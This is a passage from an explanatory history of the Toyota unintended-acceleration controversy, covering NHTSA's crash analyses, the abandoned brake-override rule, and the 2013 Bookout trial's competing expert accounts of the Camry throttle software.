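The National Academies' broader study, which NHTSA had requested in 2010, appeared in 2012. Its chapter *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* concluded that NHTSA was justified in closing its investigation of Toyota's electronic throttle.

Some of the best evidence for this came from NHTSA's investigation of 58 crashes of Camrys with electronic throttles in which someone reported or suspected unintended acceleration. NHTSA set aside six for lack of usable recorder data and 12 that did not look like unintended acceleration. A floor mat had trapped the pedal in one of the remaining 40, and NHTSA attributed the other 39 to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. In 29 of those 39, the recorder showed no braking, and in six more the driver braked only in the last second. Pressure on the accelerator was steady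 or increasing in 35 of the 39.

An electrical fault might produce the same accelerator reading as a driver's foot on the pedal. The brake readings are harder to attribute to a fault, because a driver whose car was accelerating out of control would normally brake. However, NASA had not checked the recorders' reliability, and 2005 Camrys could not have supplied such data, so the crash evidence does not directly test the software that the team reviewed.

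The review also contains a possible explanation for a higher complaint rate in Camrys with electronic throttles. NHTSA's testers noticed that the accelerator in the 2002 Camry felt somewhat like the brake pedal, and speculated that drivers might find it harder to tell the two apart. If so, the new throttle could have led to more accidents without malfunctioning.

The National Academies committee was less reassured about the software. It noted that memory shared between the software's tasks had hindered the NASA team's analysis. It inferred from NASA's description a concern that Toyota had not structured the code in a way that let anyone judge its dependability with high confidence. The committee was reviewing NHTSA's decisions and did not assess whether the agency's investigations could uncover every way that electronics might fail. NHTSA conceded that Toyota's fail-safes were imperfect because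 they did not respond to every theoretical failure, but it saw no evidence of a safety risk on the road.

### The brake-override rule

NHTSA had said it would propose a rule by the end of 2011 requiring brake override, in which the car's software cuts the throttle if the driver presses both pedals. NASA had observed that brake override protects against electronic, software and mechanical causes of unintended acceleration. It doesn't help a driver who presses only the accelerator by mistake, and it may fail if the fault is in the software that runs it.

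In April 2012, NHTSA proposed requiring brake throttle override in vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds with electronic throttles. Many manufacturers were already fitting the feature, according to Overdrive's *NHTSA proposes brake throttle override mandate*. NHTSA dropped the plan in May 2019, saying in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* that it no longer saw a safety need for the requirement. Manufacturers had by then voluntarily put brake override in all 2018 passenger vehicles, Automotive Fleet reported, though safety advocates objected that without a rule, manufacturers could leave it out of later models or sell it as an option. The withdrawal also left no federal standard for how well the systems must work, such as a maximum braking distance, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

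The same proposal would have extended to electronic throttle systems an older rule that the engine must return to idle when the driver releases the accelerator, but NHTSA withdrew that part too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Auto safety regulator scraps its proposal to prevent unintended acceleration* (2019), the agency said it first needed a broader understanding of how to design electronic control systems safely. NHTSA does not appear to have revived either part by late 2026.

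## 2013 to the present: the Bookout trial and the dispute over its software evidence

In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving Highway 69 in Oklahoma in a 2005 Camry when, by her account, the brakes would not stop the car. She used the parking brake, which left a 150-foot skid mark from the right rear tyre and a 25-foot mark from the left. The car still crossed the road at the bottom of the exit ramp and hit an embankment. Her friend and passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died of her injuries, and Bookout spent five months recovering. This account comes from Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Unintended Acceleration and the Big Bowl of "Spaghetti" Code*, which sides firmly with the plaintiffs.

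Bookout and Schwarz's family sued Toyota, blaming the electronic throttle, and the case went to trial in Oklahoma in October 2013. Several hundred similar cases were pending, but according to *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013), this was the first in which a jury heard extensive testimony from experts in embedded software, the kind built into machines.

### Who had read the code

In 2011 Toyota agreed to show its source code to the lawyers suing it. The company was confident the evidence would show no defect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota agrees to reveal computer code in sudden-acceleration cases* (2011). The plaintiffs' lawyers hired Michael Barr, an embedded-software consultant. The slides he showed the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe about 18 months of work by a team that included three other engineers from his firm. They read the code in a secure room in Maryland,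 where guards let no one bring in paper, a belt or a watch.

Barr's team had far longer than NASA's four months, and it also reviewed the monitor processor's software, which NASA never received. Denso had written that software, and Toyota did not have a copy.

The plaintiffs' other software expert was Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Koopman (2014), in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*, said he had seen a great deal of material but not the source code. He testified mainly about the system's design and how Toyota had developed it.

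Outsiders can check only part of this work because Barr's full report, about 800 pages long, is confidential. *What Toyota did* (2013) mentions a redacted version filed in a federal case, and the public also has Barr's testimony and redacted slides.

### From a flipped bit to an open throttle

Barr's theory concerns one of the 24 tasks that share the main processor. Its name is confidential, so everyone at the trial called it Task X. It calculates the throttle angle from the accelerator pedal, runs cruise control and contains many of the system's protections. Barr called it the "kitchen-sink" task. In his account, a runaway happens like this:

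1. Something corrupts the main processor's memory. Radiation can flip a bit, or a software bug can write data to the wrong place.
2. The corruption reaches the operating system's record of which tasks are alive, which has one bit for each task. If Task X's bit changes to zero, the operating system stops running Task X while the other tasks continue. Barr called this task death.
3. The last throttle command stays in memory. A separate motor-control task keeps reading it and holds the valve at that angle, whatever the driver does with the accelerator. The same corruption might also change the command.
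4. The five fail-safe modes do not respond, because their code is in Task X. Most trouble codes also depend on Task X, so the car may record nothing.
5. The watchdog does not reset the processor, because a routine driven by the hardware timer keeps restarting it.
6. The monitor processor compares its own reading of the brake pedal with the main processor's. If the driver presses or releases the brake, Task X fails to register the change. After about 0.2 seconds the monitor processor forces the throttle to idle, and about three seconds later it stalls the engine. But if the driver was already braking when Task X died, this "brake echo check" does nothing until the driver's foot comes completely off the brake.
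7. A driver who pumps the brake without fully releasing it also uses up the vacuum assist. Holding the car against a wide-open throttle then takes an average of 175 pounds of force on the pedal, according to NHTSA figures that Koopman cited, instead of 15 to 44.

Turning the car off and on again restarts Task X and erases the evidence. This would explain why so many owners described an event that happened once and left no trace. It also means an inspection after a crash could neither confirm nor refute the theory.

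### What the vehicle tests showed

Barr supported the theory with tests on Camrys. In one, Task X stopped running while cruise control was set to 68 mph, and the car went past 90 mph. The unintended acceleration lasted 30 seconds, and no fail-safe acted. In another, at about 45 mph, the driver was pressing the brake lightly when the task stopped. The accelerator no longer affected the car's speed, and again no fail-safe acted for more than 30 seconds, until the driver released the brake.

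Barr does not explain in his slides how the testers stopped Task X. But they tested the deaths of different tasks and set up particular conditions for the moment each task died, so they must have caused the failures deliberately. Nothing in the slides suggests that a task ever died on its own in a test.

The tests are good evidence about what happens after Task X dies. Barr's table of individual task deaths lists 15 of the 24 as undetected in at least one test, and some of these results came from Toyota's expert. Only one task's death made the watchdog reset the computer. But the tests do not show a sudden full-throttle runaway. If the car took the whole 30 seconds to go from 68 to 90 mph, its average acceleration was about 0.03 g, half the limit that NASA gave for cruise control. The throttle would open fully only if Task X died while the driver was pressing hard on the accelerator, or if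 something also corrupted the throttle command.

How often would a task die on the road? Bit flips are a real phenomenon, which engineers have known about in ground-level computers for more than 30 years, according to *Random hardware faults* (2014), a post on Koopman's blog. Koopman estimated their importance for one model year of Camrys. He assumed that a chip suffers a hardware fault every 100,000 hours and that 2% of faults are dangerous, which gives 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours. If 430,000 cars each run for an hour a day, then

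430,000 × 365 × 0.2 / 1,000,000 ≈ 31

dangerous faults occur each year, or one every 12 days.

This makes it hard to dismiss hardware faults as too rare to matter. But the rates are generic figures for computer chips, not measurements of Toyota's. The "dangerous" category is also much broader than the death of Task X with the throttle open, and Koopman did not estimate how many of the 31 faults would cause that.

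### Where the testimony contradicted NASA

NASA had considered this general kind of undetected malfunction and found no way for it to happen, but Barr testified that several protections NASA had relied on were missing or weaker than it believed.

| Subject | NASA's report | Trial testimony |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory hardware | Corrects one flipped bit and detects two | The 2005 Camry's main memory had no such protection |
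| Inverted copies of stored values | Protect against memory errors | No copies of the throttle command or the operating system's task data |
| Stack | At most 1,688 of 4,096 bytes, or 41% | 94%, before counting recursion |
| Watchdog | The lowest-priority task restarts it | A timer routine restarts it, so it misses most task deaths |
| Monitor processor | NASA did not analyse its software | Barr's team read it and found that it can miss the death of Task X |

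The disagreement about the memory hardware is the most serious, because error correction would have repaired the single flipped bit in Barr's theory. Barr testified that Toyota had told NASA in an email that the car had this protection. If Barr was right that the car lacked it, NASA's confidence rested partly on a false statement about the hardware, which reading the code could not have exposed. In *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, an early reading of the testimony, the safety engineer Ladkin (2013) also singled out the missing protection, but still had no clear idea of what Barr's team had found in the code.

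The operating system's data sits just beyond the stack, so a stack overflow could kill a task. Barr said Toyota's calculation of stack use had missed functions called through pointers, about 350 library and assembly-language functions, and the space the operating system needs to switch between tasks. He said the program could use about 3,850 bytes of the stack, leaving roughly 250 for recursion.

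A margin of 250 bytes is thin for a safety-critical program, but to prove that the stack overflows, Barr would have needed to show that recursion could use more than that. His slides give no figure for recursion's stack use, and NASA had not established a limit on it either. According to Barr, the cheaper 2005 Corolla had a check for stack overflow while the program was running, and the Camry did not.

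### Koopman's case against the design

Koopman argued that a safety-critical system is unsafe if any single fault can make it dangerous, because someone will eventually drive a car in which that fault occurs. He did not need to find a bug to make this argument. In the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), he called a system with this weakness "defective" in its design.

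Koopman said a safe design needs two parts that fail independently and check each other. Toyota's computer had two processors, but both pedal signals entered through the same converter on the monitor chip. A fault there could give both processors the same false reading. Many of the fail-safes also ran on the main processor, alongside the calculations they were supposed to check. Koopman said that once that processor has made a mistake, there is no reason to trust its check. He proposed that each processor read its own pedal sensor and compare the result with the other's.

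Koopman also argued that testing could not make up for the design. Toyota had driven about 35 million miles in system tests, but sold 2.1 million vehicles in 2010 alone. By his estimate, this came to an hour or two of testing for each vehicle, so a rare fault would probably appear first in a customer's car.

Koopman overstated NASA's position when he told the jury that NASA agreed with him about the single point of failure. NASA had described the system as "simplex", meaning it has one main computer with added checks, and cited a technical paper that defines the term. According to the paper, such systems fail safely after most faults but not all. NASA used the term to describe the architecture but did not call Toyota's system defective.

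The argument about architecture is stronger than the plaintiffs' argument about coding rules. Barr counted 81,514 violations of the MISRA guidelines, and Koopman cited a rule of thumb that 30 violations predict one major bug. At that rate, the Camry's engine code would contain about 2,700 major bugs. But the rule of thumb came from Toyota's data on infotainment software, and nearly all the violations NASA found involved macros. The guidelines were also voluntary, and US law did not require anyone to certify a car's software.

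Barr proposed a simple improvement in which the monitor processor would reset the main one if the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. He said the 2005 computer already had the necessary signals and spare capacity, so the change would have cost nothing per car. If he was right, Toyota could have protected drivers in case Task X stopped running, without knowing what might cause it to stop.

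### Did software cause this crash?

Toyota's lawyer suggested that Bookout had pumped the accelerator by mistake and realised too late. Toyota's software expert, who worked for Exponent, testified that no realistic fault explained the crash and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure.

The plaintiffs' main answer was the skid marks. "Toyota just couldn't explain those away," their lawyer Graham Esdale told Safety Research & Strategies. Barr also cited another expert's opinion that the car would have stopped sooner with the throttle closed, and he pointed to evidence from Schwarz that the driver was alert and braking. Inspectors had found no mechanical fault, and photographs showed no trapped floor mat.

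The skid marks show that Bookout was trying to stop, but they came from the parking brake, so they do not show which pedal her foot was on. If the throttle was open, either a software fault or Bookout pressing the accelerator by mistake could have held it open. The evidence against pedal error therefore depends heavily on Schwarz's and Bookout's accounts.

Barr acknowledged that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, but he concluded that the death of Task X, perhaps along with other tasks, was more likely than not the cause. In his slides, he listed six kinds of bug that can corrupt memory and said the Camry's code had all six, but he did not trace any of them to Task X's bit.

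David Cummings, an embedded-software engineer, published a detailed critique of this reasoning in December 2016. He had read the testimony and slides but not Toyota's code. He disclosed that several carmakers had hired his company after he reviewed the trial materials, and that confidentiality agreements kept him from describing the work. His central argument depends on where the driver's foot was when Task X died:

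| Driver's foot when Task X dies | Throttle | When the driver brakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the accelerator | Stuck open | The brake echo check returns it to idle after 0.2 seconds |
| On neither pedal | At idle, unless the task dies within milliseconds of the driver lifting off | The brakes stop the car; if the throttle is open, the brake echo check closes it |
| On the brake | Already at idle | The brakes stop the car |

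The last row matters most because Barr had emphasised that the brake echo check does not act if the driver is already braking. Cummings replied that the check is unnecessary in this case. Task X apparently runs every 8 milliseconds, so it would have set the throttle to idle while the driver's foot was moving from one pedal to the other. Bookout had also braked to leave the highway, and Barr placed the start of the acceleration on the exit ramp, so the throttle was probably at idle shortly before the supposed failure.

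For the car to run away, something had to go wrong besides the death of Task X. Barr suggested that a single memory corruption could both kill Task X and change the throttle command. This is possible, but Cummings pointed out that Barr had not identified a bug that would do it or shown that the two values were near each other in memory. Barr also called the brake echo check unreliable. On the witness stand, he could not recall the reasons without his report, and the check had worked in every test he discussed.

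Barr replied more broadly that tests had covered only a tiny sample of the possible failures. Any combination of the 24 tasks can stop running, so there are more than 16 million combinations, and the car could be in many different states for each one. Such limited testing is a good reason not to trust the fail-safes completely, but it doesn't show that a particular combination was the likely cause of a particular crash.

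Cummings's argument is persuasive against the simplest version of the theory, in which Task X dies and nothing else goes wrong. It does not refute Koopman's criticism of the design, and it would be weaker if the real code closed the throttle more slowly than the trial materials suggest. Complaint records might offer a partial test of the theory. If Task X often died while drivers were accelerating, most would brake, and many should report a surge followed by a stall about three seconds later.

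Barr told the jury that Toyota's expert had not rebutted most of his chapters or most of Koopman's opinions. Toyota may have had tactical or practical reasons for this. Bronstad (2013), in *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug*, reports that in a related federal case that August, Toyota had asked the judge to strike a report by Barr, arguing that it was an attempt to introduce a new theory. The plaintiffs' lawyer said Barr was only supplementing earlier testimony.

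### The verdict and the settlements

The jury found Toyota liable on October 24, 2013, and awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and $1.5 million to Schwarz's estate. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which allowed it to consider punitive damages, but Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could do so. Jurors stayed to discuss the trial with the judge and the plaintiffs' lawyers, and Esdale left convinced that they had been ready to punish the company.

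Bookout was a civil trial, so the plaintiffs had to show only that their explanation was more likely than not, although EEJournal's *Cars, Coding, and Carelessness* (2013) described the jury as finding Toyota "guilty" of writing fatally sloppy code. Jurors could reach that threshold by combining the skid marks, the witnesses' testimony and the criticisms of the software, even if they doubted parts of Barr's theory. The plaintiffs did not have to reproduce the failure or identify the bug, which NASA's standard for a finding would probably have required. The verdict made Toyota legally responsible for this crash, but it did not establish how often Task X stops running or whether software caused other owners' accidents.

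Toyota continued to deny that its throttle system was flawed. In December 2012 it had agreed to pay $1.6 billion to settle owners' claims for economic losses, without admitting the claims. After the Oklahoma verdict, the remaining federal trials went on hold, and by summer 2014 Toyota was settling hundreds of cases. Koopman wrote that year that Bookout's was the only case about the safety of the throttle software to have gone to trial.

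In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a federal criminal investigation into its misleading statements to the public about floor mats and sticking pedals. The case did not concern the software.

### The debate since

Many engineers found the criticisms of Toyota's software plausible. Ladkin (2013), in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit*, found it believable that code could be so poorly designed when no regulator had to assess it. The blog post *Not To Pick On Toyota* (2019) recommended Koopman's talk as a guide to the risks of embedded software and drew a comparison with the Boeing 737 MAX. Bagnara (2021), in *On the Toyota UA Case and Liability*, still used the trial to teach automotive software engineers about legal responsibility.

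In *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict*, Cummings (2017) drew the opposite lesson, warning that any engineer at a large company might see "highly questionable accusations" against their software repeated in public. Both lessons can be right, since a program can be badly designed and still not have caused a given crash.

Safety Research & Strategies remained unconvinced by the pedal-error explanation, and in *A Tipping Point* it mocked the idea that experienced drivers had suddenly begun to confuse their pedals just as electronic throttles arrived. The timing is less odd if, as NHTSA speculated, the new accelerator was easier to mistake for the brake.

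The consultancy had also called for a federal regulation on functional safety, which means keeping a system safe when its electronics or software fail. NHTSA published a study on electronic throttles in petrol cars generally, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System*, but in 2019 it withdrew its proposed throttle rule.
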